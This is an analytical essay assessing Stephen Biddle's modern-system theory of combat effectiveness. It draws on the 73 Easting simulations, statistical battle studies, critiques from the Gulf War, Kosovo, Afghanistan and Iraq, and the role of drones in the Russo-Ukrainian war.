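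Christenson and Zirkle entered the position and route of each vehicle by hand into the Army's version of Janus, which represents individual vehicles and uses chance to determine the results of their fire. They expected to have to adjust the scenario to match history, but average losses over three runs were close to the real ones without adjustment. Some errors may have cancelled out. The simulated American tanks fired 477 rounds, compared with 125 in the real battle, partly because the researchers had no data on the ammunition the real tanks used. Their version of the program could not run the storm settings, so they limited ordinary sights to 400 metres.

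Biddle built on this scenario and changed a few features at a time. The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles in all.

| Run | Iraqi tank positions | Warning of the attack | American technology | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, close to the real battle | Behind berms | None | Thermal sights and air supremacy | 2 |
| Both Iraqi errors corrected | Dug in | Given | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Almost 50 |
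| Only positions corrected | Dug in | None | Thermal sights and air supremacy | 5 |
| Only warning corrected | Behind berms | Given | Thermal sights and air supremacy | About 2 |
| No thermal sights, one error | Behind berms | Given | Air supremacy only | 39 |
| No thermal sights, both errors | Behind berms | None | Air supremacy only | 16 |
| Neither technology, both errors | Behind berms | None | Neither | 40 |
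| Clumsy American formation, both errors | Behind berms | None | Thermal sights and air supremacy | More than 25 |

Correcting the positions alone raises American losses by three vehicles, and correcting the warning alone barely raises them. Correcting both raises American losses by nearly 48 vehicles and reduces Iraqi losses from 86 vehicles to about 30.

A properly dug tank position is a ramp. The tank waits at the deep end, entirely below ground, while its commander watches from the hatch. When he sees a target, the tank drives up until its turret clears the surface, and fires. In a sandstorm he sees nothing until the Americans are close, so his tank stays hidden and their thermal sights can't detect it at long range. Both sides then start shooting at short range, where the American advantage is much smaller. This only works if the crew is in the tank. If the crew isn't warned, even a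 well-hidden tank stands idle until the Americans drive up to it. The crew also needs the dug position, because even a fully alert crew behind a berm dies before it can see who is shooting.

The runs with fewer American advantages follow the same pattern. Without thermal sights, the Americans lose 39 vehicles when the Iraqis make one mistake and 16 when they make both. Without thermal sights or air supremacy, the Americans lose 40 even when the Iraqis make both mistakes. Mistakes therefore hurt a defender more when the attacker has more technology.

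In the last run, the Americans have all their technology and the Iraqis make all their original errors, but the Americans arrive strung out over 30 kilometres, as a poorly trained unit might. Small groups reach the Iraqi line one after another. Each destroys some tanks from a distance, but not enough to stop the surviving Iraqis from hitting back.

### A wider gap between good and bad armies

Biddle concluded from these runs that technology could not keep the attackers' losses low against a defence that made no serious mistakes. He also found that when the Americans had a large technological lead, a single uncorrected mistake by the defenders was enough for the Americans to annihilate them. New weapons therefore widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, as his later theory also predicts.

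The table supports the second lesson better than the first. It includes no run in which Americans with older equipment face a careful defender, so it cannot show how much their technology helped against one. The technology may have helped somewhat, but the Americans had only 68 vehicles, so without it they could have lost at most about 18 more.

"Error-free" is also a higher standard than it may seem. Janus gives every crew American-level gunnery and discipline unless the user enters a mistake, so the Americans who lost almost 50 vehicles were in effect fighting American-quality soldiers with Iraqi equipment. The real Guard could not have matched that performance just by digging ramps and giving its lookouts radios, because it shot badly, maintained its vehicles badly and could not coordinate its fire.

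This conflicted with the main lesson that governments took from the war. Malkasian recounts in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that the victory spread the belief that the United States was going through a revolution in military affairs, a claimed break in warfare in which new technology, doctrine and organisation together make older forces uncompetitive. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) reports that Chinese officers, who also studied the war closely, mainly concluded that they needed joint operations, but paid less attention to the training behind the American performance. Biddle thought the war had shown a new ability to punish mistakes, which is worth much less against an enemy who makes few of them. He warned the Pentagon against cutting training to pay for new weapons.

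The simulations leave doubt about how much each cause mattered. The Army ran its own simulation with better Iraqi positions and got a much more one-sided American victory than Biddle did. He attributes the difference to the ramps, because the Army modelled tanks whose turrets were always showing. This explanation is reasonable, but it means his most striking number depends on one detail of how tanks dig in.

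Christenson and Zirkle gave more of the credit to thermal sights. When they gave both sides these sights, the Americans lost nearly two vehicles for every Iraqi one, even though many Iraqi tanks still faced the wrong way. When they also turned the Iraqi tanks towards the attack, the Americans lost about 65 of their 67 vehicles. In clear weather, with the original equipment, the two sides lost about equally. These results are compatible with Biddle's, since none of these runs used the ramps that would have hidden the Iraqi tanks. They also suggest that the storm mattered a great deal, although the Americans would have had aircraft overhead on a clear day, and Biddle notes that the battles fought in daylight were just as lopsided.

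The Marines lost very few vehicles, which is harder to explain. In the run closest to their situation, with air supremacy, no thermal sights and both Iraqi errors, the attackers lose 16 of 68 vehicles. Part of the reason must be that the Iraqi gunners in Janus were much better than the real ones. If so, the simulated losses are probably too high for a battle against real Iraqi troops, and Iraqi incompetence may account for more of the real result than the table suggests.

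### Would skill or technology alone have been enough?

The journal *International Security*, which had published Biddle's article, printed three critiques of it in 1997. He replied in the same issue with *The Gulf Debate Redux* (1997), and point by point in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997).

The political scientist Daryl Press made the most direct challenge. According to Biddle, Press argued that either better soldiers or better weapons would have been enough to produce the outcome. His evidence for skill was the fighting at the Burqan oil field in Kuwait, where Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi counterattack without loss. To show the effect of technology, he cited Wadi al Batin, where American tanks fought at close range and won easily. Press thought a more skilful defence would have made little difference there, because Iraqi guns could hardly hurt an M1 tank.

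Biddle replied that Burqan was the wrong kind of battle to consider, because the Marines were defending there, and the question was how the Coalition had taken prepared positions with so few losses. Defenders have often repelled clumsy attacks with little loss. In 1973, for example, an Israeli force stopped an Iraqi armoured division without losing anyone. Press had anticipated this objection and pointed out that the Marines also counterattacked. But they struck Iraqis who were moving or waiting in the open, and Biddle thought such encounters favour the more skilful side more than any other kind of fighting.

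At Wadi al Batin the Iraqis were close to the Americans but still fought badly. At least 76 of their T-72 tanks, firing from stationary positions at point-blank range, scored between four and eleven hits in total. Even so, they destroyed four M1s by hitting them in the side or rear, where the armour is thin. Better troops would have looked for such shots and would also have had many easier targets, since VII Corps sent about as many Bradleys into close combat as M1s.

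Press and Biddle disagree largely because they were explaining different results. Press wanted to explain a one-sided victory, and counted Israel's 1967 victory as another. Biddle wanted to explain losses less than a tenth as high as Israel's. He accepts that a gap in skill was enough in 1967, so Press is probably right that skill alone could have given the Coalition a victory of that kind. Press's claim about technology looks weaker. Units with M1A1s regularly lose to skilled opponents in the Californian desert, and the simulated regiment lost more than 70 per cent of its vehicles to a careful defence. Neither skill nor technology alone explains a death rate of one in 3,000.

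The other critics gave more credit to air power. By Biddle's account, Keaney (1997) argued in *The Linkage of Air and Ground Power in the Future of Conflict* that bombing had left the Iraqis unable to move, reinforce or coordinate, with only isolated pockets still resisting. Keaney had co-written the summary report of the Air Force's official survey of the air war. In *What the Gulf War Can (and Cannot) Tell Us about the Future*, Mahnken and Watts (1997) reportedly took a similar view of the bombing and proposed that "situation awareness", or how well each side understood what was happening around it, was a better explanation.

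Biddle answered that the supposedly paralysed Iraqi army had moved about five divisions into the path of VII Corps after the ground war began. Iraqi troops had also performed about as badly in the 1980s against Iran, which posed no serious threat from the air, so bombing cannot have made them incompetent. He found situation awareness too vague to test. Mahnken and Watts had illustrated it with the battles of Burqan and Khafji, but in both the Iraqis surprised the Coalition and still lost heavily.

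All three of these critics also accused Biddle of resting a theory of war on one simulated battle. He replied that the simulation took up about eight of the article's 40 pages, and that his case against the rival explanations came from the rest of the war. This is true, but his case for his own explanation depends on the simulation more than one would expect from its length. In the war itself, the Iraqis made mistakes and the Coalition had better weapons nearly everywhere, so the historical evidence cannot show what would have happened if the Iraqis had made fewer mistakes.

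The battle of 73 Easting involved about 100 of the 1,200 or more armoured vehicles in the Iraqi blocking force, and 15 kilometres of a front more than 80 kilometres long. Keaney objected that the battle was unusual, but the other battles against that force ended in much the same way. However, Biddle tested the effect of changing the mistakes and the technology only for 73 Easting, which was fought on open desert in a sandstorm. He offered his wider claim, that modern technology magnifies differences in skill, as a hypothesis.

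## What statistical tests and critics say about the modern-system thesis

A single simulated battle can suggest that skill and technology multiply each other's effects, but showing that the modern system explains victory in general requires evidence from many battles or wars. Researchers must then measure each side's strength and the result numerically, and much of the disagreement about Biddle's theory comes from how they choose these measures.

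### Predicting winners from national power

Most statistical studies of war measure power with the Composite Indicator of National Capability (CINC) from the Correlates of War project, which catalogues wars since 1816. *The Balance of Power and War* lists its six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A country's score is its average share of the world total in each. The score does not account for an army's training, and it counts population the same way whether or not the state can arm its people.

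In *Military Power*, Biddle used the Correlates of War data to check how often the side with the larger economy, population, military budget or army won. These measures predicted the winner little better than a coin toss. The sophistication of each side's weapons, judged by their age, was also only weakly related to results. *Deficiency of Disparity* similarly argues that broad indices such as the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) help to explain long rivalries between states but are poor at predicting particular conflicts, which also depend on doctrine, readiness and the ability to send forces far from home.

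Resources may still matter even if the standard capability index predicts outcomes poorly. A much weaker state usually gives way without fighting unless it has some other advantage, such as allies, difficult terrain or a better army, so few wars are mismatches that numbers alone would have settled. The index may also combine useful data badly. PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power* likewise reports that the standard capability ratio does no better than random guessing, but adds that researchers used machine learning to build a more accurate score from the same data sources.

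Other researchers dispute the finding itself. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compares wealth, democracy and military capability as predictors of victory in wars between states, and finds that relative military capability is the strongest and most consistent.

### The battle data

Whole wars are an awkward test of a theory about fighting, because a weak but stubborn state can outlast a strong one that loses interest. Biddle therefore also tested his theory on battles, mainly using CDB90, a dataset that Trevor Dupuy's research firm compiled for the U.S. Army. Biddle and Long (2004) report in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* that Army reviewers checked 159 entries from eight battles in 1984 and judged 67 per cent of them wrong and another 18 per cent questionable. The Army then corrected the data twice. Biddle and Long removed duplicate battles, which left 381 from the twentieth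 century. They also compared 33 entries with official histories and corrected the six that were still off by 20 per cent or more.

Nobody knows how Dupuy's firm chose the battles. They come from only 18 of the century's 46 interstate wars. The United States, Germany or Israel fought in 85 per cent of the battles, and only one battle is from the Vietnam War.

The dataset's worst flaw for Biddle's purposes is that it doesn't measure force employment. It records troops, tanks, guns, aircraft sorties and casualties, but not whether the defenders were arranged in depth or the attackers used covered routes. It also counts tanks without giving their type. Biddle could therefore test his theory only through its indirect consequences. For example, if better weapons mainly hurt armies that expose themselves, the gap between good and bad armies should have grown over the century, while battles between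 two armies that both use the modern system should have changed much less. He concluded that the statistics fit his theory better than they fit explanations based on numbers or technology. But a growing gap would also appear if some other trait, such as wealth or education, determined which armies could handle modern war.

### Schooling, coups and culture

Biddle and Long used the battles to examine the popular claim that democracies fight better. The political scientist David Lake had observed in 1992 that democracies win more of their wars. Some scholars think this is because elected leaders avoid wars they might lose. Others think citizens of democracies make better soldiers, with more initiative and loyalty to the state. Biddle and Long suspected that other traits that often accompany democracy explained the apparent advantage.

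They scored each battle by its loss-exchange ratio, the attackers' casualties divided by the defenders'. They measured human capital by average years of schooling, and they measured relations between the government and the army by which side had suffered more coups in the five years before the war. They measured culture by each country's main religion, a measure they admit is extremely crude. Missing data reduced the sample to 223 battles.

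The table gives the estimated effect of each trait on the logarithm of the loss-exchange ratio. A negative number means attackers with more of the trait lost fewer men for each defender lost. A star marks an effect that would appear by chance less than one time in twenty if the trait made no difference.

| Attacker compared with defender | Democracy and material factors only | Schooling, coups and religion added | Religion left out |
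|---|---|---|---|
| Larger share of the troops | 0.357 | 0.514 | 0.152 |
| More democratic | −0.224* | 0.362* | −0.107 |
| More schooling | – | −1.126* | −0.142 |
| Fewer coups | – | −0.148 | −0.294* |
| More coups | – | 0.399* | 0.531* |
| Variation explained | 4% | 42% | 8% |

Democracy seems to help attackers, but it seems to hurt them once the analysis controls for schooling, coups and religion. Biddle and Long conclude that democracies' apparent advantage in battle comes mostly from better-educated recruits, calmer relations between governments and officers, and culture. They leave open whether democracy itself produces these traits, in which case it would still help armies indirectly.

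The effect of coups has the clearest link to force employment. A ruler who fears his own officers may purge them, rotate commanders, promote for loyalty and stop units from communicating with one another. These measures make a coup harder, but they also make it hard for junior leaders to learn to act on their own, as the modern system requires. Counting coups is a poor way to detect this problem, though. *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* objects that a country can go without coups because its officers accept civilian control, as in the United States, or because its ruler watches and purges them, as Saddam Hussein did in Iraq.

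Without culture, the share of variation explained by Biddle and Long's model falls from 42 to 8 per cent, and schooling no longer has a clear effect. Yet the two cultural pairings they single out as most important cover very few countries: American battles against Japan and North Korea between 1943 and 1951, and Israeli battles against Arab opponents between 1948 and 1982. They accept that something other than culture may set these countries apart. Wealth is one possibility, because the Americans and Israelis were generally richer than their opponents and the model left wealth out. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* found that the tendency of democracies to win wars similarly depended on whether Israel counted as a Western democracy.

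The number of battles also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Biddle and Long used the same values for a country's schooling, coup record and religion in every battle of a war, so the 223 battles provide far fewer than 223 independent comparisons of these traits.

Troop numbers, tanks and aircraft had no clear effect in any version. Artillery had one in the full version, where more guns per soldier went with heavier relative losses for attackers. Biddle and Long count this against the theory that artillery favours the defence, but by their own definitions it supports the theory. They also argue that mistakes in CDB90 cannot explain their positive findings, because random errors hide real effects more often than they create false ones. This is a fair defence, but random errors in the troop figures also tend to pull the estimated effect of numbers towards zero, so the lack of a clear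 effect is weak evidence that numbers do not matter.

### Losing fewer men and winning the battle

In *On the Production of Victory* (2002), Rotte and Schmidt reached almost the opposite conclusion about numbers, finding that numerical superiority remained crucial throughout the period they studied, 1600 to 1973. They treated battle as a production process, with troops, leadership, morale and surprise as inputs and success as the output. They also found that leadership, morale and surprise continued to matter as weapons improved.

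Biddle and Long point out that the two studies differ in several ways, although both rely on Dupuy's data. Rotte and Schmidt included more than 200 battles from before the twentieth century. In Biddle's theory, numbers can matter more in that period because armies did not yet face the firepower that makes massed troops in the open so vulnerable. Rotte and Schmidt also used the dataset's ratings of morale and surprise. The people who made these judgements knew how each battle had ended, which made it easy to credit the winning army with qualities such as good leadership.

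The most important difference is that Rotte and Schmidt examined who won, while Biddle and Long examined the loss-exchange ratio, which compares the two sides' losses. The Soviet Union won the Winter War of 1939–40 but lost more than five men for every Finn lost, so it succeeded by the first measure and did very badly by the second. A large army can take a position despite much heavier losses than the defender's, so numbers may decide who wins without improving the ratio. Biddle and Long concede that a state with far greater numbers might outlast an opponent it cannot beat on the battlefield, and national production adds to this advantage in a long war.

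Their choice of measure suits Biddle's original puzzle of why the Coalition lost so few people in 1991. It also distinguishes a narrow win from a rout. But it cannot support a general claim that numbers do not win battles, and Rotte and Schmidt's result is a good reason to think they often do.

### Whether the modern system is a cause or a channel

In *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012), Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz ran the most direct statistical test of Biddle's theory. They judged whether armies had used the modern system in the decisive engagements of wars, and found that armies that used it won more often. The result supports Biddle's emphasis on force employment, but it does not explain why some armies learn the modern system and others do not.

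A country's wealth, schooling or politics may affect its performance in battle by influencing whether its army adopts the modern system. For example, a rich country can afford long training and has plenty of literate recruits, so its army learns the modern system and wins. Biddle and Long described traits such as schooling and civil-military relations as deeper causes of how armies fight, and used them partly because nobody had good data on force employment.

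Wealth may also help in ways unrelated to cover and dispersion, such as paying for spare parts, ammunition and field hospitals. If so, a poor army that mastered the modern system would still be at a disadvantage. Grauer and Horowitz's result is compatible with both explanations.

They chose each war's decisive engagement, which requires knowing how the war ended and leaves out the long, indecisive fighting in which most soldiers die. Even a decisive engagement can be misleading. China won the campaign around Lang Son in its 1979 war with Vietnam, but the Vietnamese fought well enough to persuade China that going on to Hanoi was not worth it.

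The political scientist Michael Beckley made the strongest case that wealth explains military effectiveness. In 2010 he reanalyzed the corrected battle data that Biddle and Long had used, and traced effectiveness to economic development. Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010) presents his work as a challenge to theories based on democracy, Western culture or civil-military relations. Development is different from the size of an economy, which Biddle had found to be a poor predictor. A populous country can have a large economy and still be too poor to school its recruits or maintain its tanks. Beckley's finding is therefore easier to reconcile with Biddle's theory than it first appears, but it suggests that the ability to use the modern system depends less on choice than Biddle's case studies imply.

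Countries that combine these traits in unusual ways would help separate the explanations. Biddle and Long name several, including interwar France, a democracy, and two non-democracies, Nazi Germany and North Vietnam. North Vietnam is especially interesting because it was poor and Biddle thinks it fought skilfully, but the battle data contain almost nothing about it.

### Whether the theory is circular

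Historians and strategists raised different doubts about the book. In June 2005 the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published a roundtable with essays by Eliot Cohen, Lawrence Freedman, Martin van Creveld, and Horowitz with Stephen Rosen. Not every essay was hostile. Horowitz and Rosen (2005), in *Evolution or Revolution?*, called the book "a major contribution to the analysis of military power". Biddle answered the essays in *Military Power: A Reply*.

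The most fundamental objection is that the theory may be circular. If an analyst infers from an army's heavy defeat that it had not mastered the modern system, and then uses that failure to explain the defeat, no defeat could count against the theory.

Biddle argues in defence that the modern system is a list of particular techniques, which a researcher can look for without knowing who won. In his later work on Iraq, he insisted that his findings rest on the soldiers' observed actions, not on an overall judgement of their skill. This defence works well for some of his evidence. Maps and orders show how shallow the British defences were in March 1918, and the Iraqi berms at 73 Easting could be photographed.

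The definition of the modern system is harder to apply to a whole army. Most armies use some of the techniques and neglect others, and a researcher who knows the result will be tempted to give most weight to whichever failings came before a defeat. This happened in the study of the 2008 war in Georgia, where the Russian breakthrough determined the estimate of how exposed the Georgian troops had been. Many applications of the definition risk becoming circular in this way, although the definition itself is not. Researchers could reduce the risk by having people rate each army's methods without telling them who won, or by publishing the ratings before a war starts.

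### Weapon age as a measure of technology

Biddle measures technology by the dates when tanks and aircraft entered service, but those dates are a poor guide to what the weapons can do decades later. The B-52 bomber entered service in 1955, so his measure would count it as a 1950s weapon even in 2001, when the United States used it to drop satellite-guided bombs on Afghanistan. The measure also leaves out radios, ammunition, infantry weapons and sensors such as the thermal sights used in the Gulf War.

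The measure is rough because CDB90 does not identify weapon models. The usual alternative, military spending per soldier, is also flawed because it varies for reasons other than weapon quality. Biddle and Long note that conscripts cost less than professionals, that navies and air forces spend more per head than armies, and that the United States spends heavily on transport and on its soldiers' comfort.

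The objection still holds, and it matters because a poor measure of technology will make technology look unimportant. The weak relationship Biddle found between weapons and results is therefore not strong evidence for his theory. His simulations of 73 Easting avoid this problem by adding and removing particular equipment, so they are better evidence about technology than his statistics.

### Air power and Kosovo

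Biddle limited his theory to land campaigns, and critics have complained that it neglects air and naval power. It includes aircraft only as a help or a threat to ground forces, so it does not cover wars in which a government gives up because of bombing or a blockade.

Kosovo is a difficult case for the modern-system thesis. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in the spring of 1999, and President Slobodan Milosevic then withdrew his forces from the province. NATO gained control of territory without fighting a ground campaign. The Yugoslav army in Kosovo had survived the bombing fairly well by hiding, dispersing and building decoys, much as Biddle would expect, but Milosevic still lost control of the province.

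Air power may not have done this alone. A letter published in Air & Space Forces Magazine the following year quoted General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in the war, as saying that allied ground forces deserved "an awful lot of the credit". Its writer also rejected the claim that NATO had never been close to preparing an invasion. If Milosevic gave in partly because he expected an invasion, ground forces contributed to the outcome even though they did not fight.

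Biddle can fairly reply that he set out to explain battles, not the decisions of governments. Kosovo therefore does not refute his theory, but this reply narrows what the theory covers. Some states can now pursue territorial aims from the air, and for those wars a theory of land combat explains only why the bombing takes so long. The theory is similarly limited at sea, where fleets have no terrain to use for cover.

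### Afghanistan in 2001

In October 2001 the United States began bombing the Taliban government of Afghanistan. Small teams of American special forces joined local militias, mainly the Northern Alliance, and directed precision bombs onto Taliban positions. The regime lost its last major city in early December. Supporters of this "Afghan model" concluded that air power and a few spotters could now do most of an army's work, even with poorly trained allies on the ground.

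Biddle thought this described only the first weeks. The Taliban at first occupied exposed positions on ridgelines, which bombs destroyed. The survivors, especially al-Qaeda's foreign fighters, soon learned to disperse and dig in, and the militias then had to assault them on foot. In Operation Anaconda, in March 2002, the Americans concentrated their surveillance on an area about ten kilometres by ten. By Biddle's account, they found fewer than half the enemy positions before their troops ran into them.

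This is good evidence that hiding still worked against the best sensors of the time. It explains the Taliban's fall less convincingly, because many Afghan commanders changed sides once they saw who was winning, and a government whose soldiers defect can collapse however well its remaining troops dig in. Defenders of the Afghan model are right that bombing helped bring the regime down quickly, but Biddle is also right that close combat was still necessary to clear the fighters who refused to leave.

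### Iraq in 2003

American and British forces took about three weeks to capture Baghdad in 2003, again with light losses. Many officials and commentators credited the speed of the advance, precision weapons and superior knowledge of the battlefield. Biddle examined this explanation using 176 interviews with participants on both sides, and concluded that the light losses may also have depended on Iraqi weaknesses.

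Some of his evidence weakens the claims about speed and information. Despite the pace of the advance, Iraq moved parts of four Republican Guard divisions into its path. Iraqi observers in civilian clothes walked up to American units, counted the vehicles and went home to report. The rush may have helped the defenders once, when an American maintenance company took a wrong turn and drove into an ambush at Nasiriyah. This apparent victory seems to have encouraged some Iraqi soldiers to stay and fight when they had been planning to desert.

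The interviews also showed that many Iraqi regulars had little desire to fight. One battalion had 520 soldiers before the war, but 90 deserted before the bombing began and only 150 remained when the commander surrendered. Company commanders in another brigade had orders to send their men home as soon as the bombing started. Biddle uses such cases to show that Iraqi morale had broken before the American advance, so the speed of the advance was not the cause. These cases support his view that Iraqi weaknesses kept American losses low, but they are poor evidence for the modern system, which is a theory about how soldiers survive under fire and explains little about an army whose soldiers have left.

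## Drones in Ukraine as a test of the thesis

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022, is the kind of war Biddle's theory is about. Two large armies with heavy weapons are fighting over territory, and most of their soldiers, unlike many Iraqi soldiers in 2003, have stayed to fight. Both armies also use small, cheap drones by the million, which no army had done before.

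If Biddle is right, the two armies should respond to drones by spreading out, hiding better and jamming the drones' control signals, and their losses and gains should move back towards the patterns of earlier wars. If drones are a revolution in military affairs, armies that keep the old methods should become uncompetitive, however well they use them. Everyone in this dispute expects a column of tanks on an open road to fail, but they disagree about an army that hides, disperses and coordinates its weapons well. Under Biddle's theory, such an army should survive and still be able to attack.

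### Comparisons with earlier wars

Biddle (2022), in *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver*, disputed the view of many commentators that year that Russia's failures outside Kyiv and Odesa showed new technology was making defence dominant. In September 2022 a Ukrainian offensive near Kharkiv broke through thin Russian lines and retook several thousand square kilometres in days. The following summer a Ukrainian offensive in the south ran into deep, mined defences and gained less than 20 kilometres. Biddle attributes such differences mainly to the depth of the defences and the reserves behind them, since the weapons were much the same. Gains in the world wars varied as widely, for example between the Somme and Operation Michael.

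In 2023 Biddle added figures on losses, in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Back in the Trenches* and a shorter article for Military Times. He compared tank losses in Ukraine with earlier ones because many people saw the burnt-out tanks there as proof that the tank was obsolete.

| Force and period | Tanks lost, as a share of those it started with |
|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine, first 18 months | More than half each |
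| Germany, 1943 | 113% |
| Germany, 1944 | 122% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 109% |
| Soviet Union, 1944 | 80% |
| British armour on the continent, three days of Goodwood | More than a third |
| British tanks at Amiens, four days in August 1918 | 98% |

Losses can exceed 100 per cent because factories delivered new tanks during the year. Few people in 1918 or 1943 concluded that the tank was obsolete.

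One published objection is that most of the British tank losses at Amiens were mechanical failures. Early tanks broke down constantly, and breakdowns don't show how deadly the enemy's weapons were. This objection rules out the most striking row of the table but not the figures from the Second World War. Those figures are weak evidence for another reason, since they depend on how many tanks a country built and how freely its generals risked them. An army that keeps its tanks hidden far behind the front will lose few of them but also get little use out of them. A low loss rate can therefore mean either that a weapon still works or that commanders have stopped using it.

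Biddle made a similar comparison for artillery. Assuming that artillery caused 85 per cent of Russian casualties, and using Ukraine's estimate of the total, he calculated about eight casualties for every hundred rounds fired, compared with about two in the First World War and three in the Second. He saw this as a steady rise that adaptation had kept slow. Russian jamming, for example, had made the satellite-guided HIMARS rockets that Ukraine received in June 2022 much less accurate, and troops on both sides had dispersed and taken cover. *New Precision Strike Weapons in the Russo-Ukrainian War* describes a wider pattern in which people stop calling a weapon revolutionary after it disappoints them in battle.

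Drones have not followed that pattern so far, and the artillery comparison is out of date because drones have since replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties. Biddle's 2023 figures predate most of this growth. In November 2025, Saada, Thotli and colleagues (2025) asked him in *Office Hours @ TMP* about Europe's plan for a "drone wall" against Russian incursions. He expected the defence to be porous and expensive, because stopping cheap drones takes huge numbers of cheap, short-range weapons. He did not return to the comparison with earlier wars.

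### How a front watched by drones works

Most attacks begin with a reconnaissance drone. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews, reports that drones supply 86 per cent of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders. The reconnaissance crew enters what it sees into Delta, a Ukrainian network that puts reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers on a shared map. A strike crew then launches a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which its pilot steers into a vehicle hatch or a trench while watching the camera feed through goggles. The process can take a few minutes, and sometimes only seconds.

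Defenders try to jam the radio link between pilot and drone. In 2023 most FPV drones used two frequency bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz, so a jammer needed to cover only those. By 2025 crews had spread across frequencies from roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and there were too few jammers to cover the whole range. Early drones also sent analogue video that anyone with the right receiver could watch, so defenders could see where a drone was heading. Digital links that hop between frequencies have largely stopped this.

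A fibre-optic drone avoids radio jamming because the picture and the pilot's commands travel through a hair-thin glass cable that it unwinds as it flies. Defenders have to shoot the drone down, catch it in netting or stay out of its sight, though the cable can also snag or break. Other drones carry software that steers them over the last stretch if the link to the pilot fails. The Russians also use a fixed-wing drone, the Molniya, to carry a smaller FPV drone towards the front and release it there.

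All this makes movement dangerous far behind the front line. *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the War in Ukraine*, which the think tank CSIS published after its author's visits up to October 2025, reports that driving within 15 kilometres of the front is difficult or impossible. Infantry must walk 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions, a single gun or armoured vehicle can face dozens of attacks a day, and headquarters are moving deep underground.

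Attackers have responded by splitting into very small groups. Vivdych (2026), in *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes*, reported that Russian soldiers near Lyman were still trying to slip through Ukrainian lines in groups of two to four in late November 2026. This takes the dispersion and concealment Biddle describes much further. But a group of ten can have some men fire while others move, which two men can hardly do, and two men who reach a village cannot hold it for long. According to *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, attacking troops must therefore disperse to approach, gather quickly to take an objective, and then disperse again. Gathering is the most dangerous part. Kofman and Evans (2026), in *Update from the Battlefield*, found that Russian infiltration had failed to produce meaningful gains.

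### The case for a revolution

Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, makes the most developed case that these changes are a revolution. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), he argues that forces which keep using the old methods during such a change become "decisively noncompetitive". In the American version of this idea from the 1990s, a few expensive, precise weapons were supposed to replace many older ones. In Ukraine, precise weapons have become cheap enough to use in large numbers, which he calls "affordable precise mass".

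He reports that Ukraine made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025, and that drone units make up 20 per cent of its personnel but inflict over 80 per cent of enemy casualties. Drones with a range of 30 to 300 kilometres also attack the depots, headquarters and reserves that supply the front.

His argument about air power is the most damaging to existing Western doctrine. NATO armies expect to move freely once their aircraft control the sky. But a fighter at 10,000 metres can do little against hundreds of small drones flying just above the trees, so an army could win air superiority and still be unable to move on the ground. He thinks the new weapons favour the defence, at least for now, whereas earlier military revolutions generally favoured the attacker.

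Molloy comes to similar conclusions. She says drones account for about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones. The 2025 figure is a little higher than Zagorodnyuk's total for all drones, so both numbers are approximate. Many of the people she interviewed build or fly drones for a living and may overrate them.

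Other estimates of drones' share of casualties are somewhat lower. Salinas and LeVay (2025), in *Military Revolutions from the Spanish Tercio to First-Person View Drones*, give 60 to 70 per cent, and *America's Drone Delusion*, an essay from December 2025, gives up to 70 per cent in some parts of the front. The share probably rose over this period. Counts based on video are likely to overstate it, because drones film their own hits, while most casualties from shells and mines are not filmed. Even so, drones are the main cause of casualties in all of these estimates.

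Drones look less exceptional by Biddle's measure for artillery, casualties per hundred shells. Ukraine counted somewhat more than 400,000 Russian casualties in 2025. If drones caused 80 per cent of them and Ukraine used all 4 million drones, every hundred drones caused about eight casualties, the same as his figure for shells. Molloy's estimate that Ukraine used just over 200,000 drones a month would raise this to about 13. The comparison is rough because many drones attacked vehicles or only carried cameras, but it suggests that drones cause so many casualties mainly because Ukraine uses so many of them.

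### Why the main killer may not decide the war

Artillery caused most casualties in both world wars, but the side with more guns often failed to advance. A weapon's share of casualties shows how soldiers were killed or wounded, but not what would have happened without that weapon.

Taken literally, Zagorodnyuk's figures mean that a soldier in a drone unit causes about 16 times as many casualties as a soldier elsewhere in the army. They do not justify turning all of Ukraine's infantry into drone pilots, because Russian soldiers cross open ground, where drones can find them, largely to take positions that Ukrainian infantry hold. The drones and the infantry make each other more effective, so it makes no sense to credit the casualties to the drones alone.

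Whether drones have been decisive in Ukraine depends on the alternative they are compared with. If Ukraine alone had lost its drones, without a replacement, it would probably have given up much more ground, because it was short of infantry and at times of artillery shells. Compared with that alternative, drones were probably decisive for where the front line is. The answer is much less clear if neither side had drones, or if Ukraine had plenty of shells and a modern air force. *America's Drone Delusion* argues that drones are so effective in Ukraine partly because neither side controls the air or can manoeuvre on a large scale.

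In May 2025, Salinas and LeVay called drones the start of a military revolution in War on the Rocks, but by February 2026 they were revising that view in the same publication. They cited the historian Jeremy Black's suggestion that cavalry dominated medieval battlefields because the states that had once trained good infantry had collapsed. A weapon can look unbeatable because the armies facing it have lost a capability they once had.

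Other sceptics stress how rare military revolutions are. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* notes that the strategist Andrew Krepinevich counted only ten since the fourteenth century. It also cites Biddle's list of inventions that people prematurely declared revolutionary, from dynamite to the atom bomb. But Ukraine has changed its tactics and created a separate branch of its forces for drones, which arguably meets the usual definition of a military revolution, so rarity alone does not prove the sceptics right.

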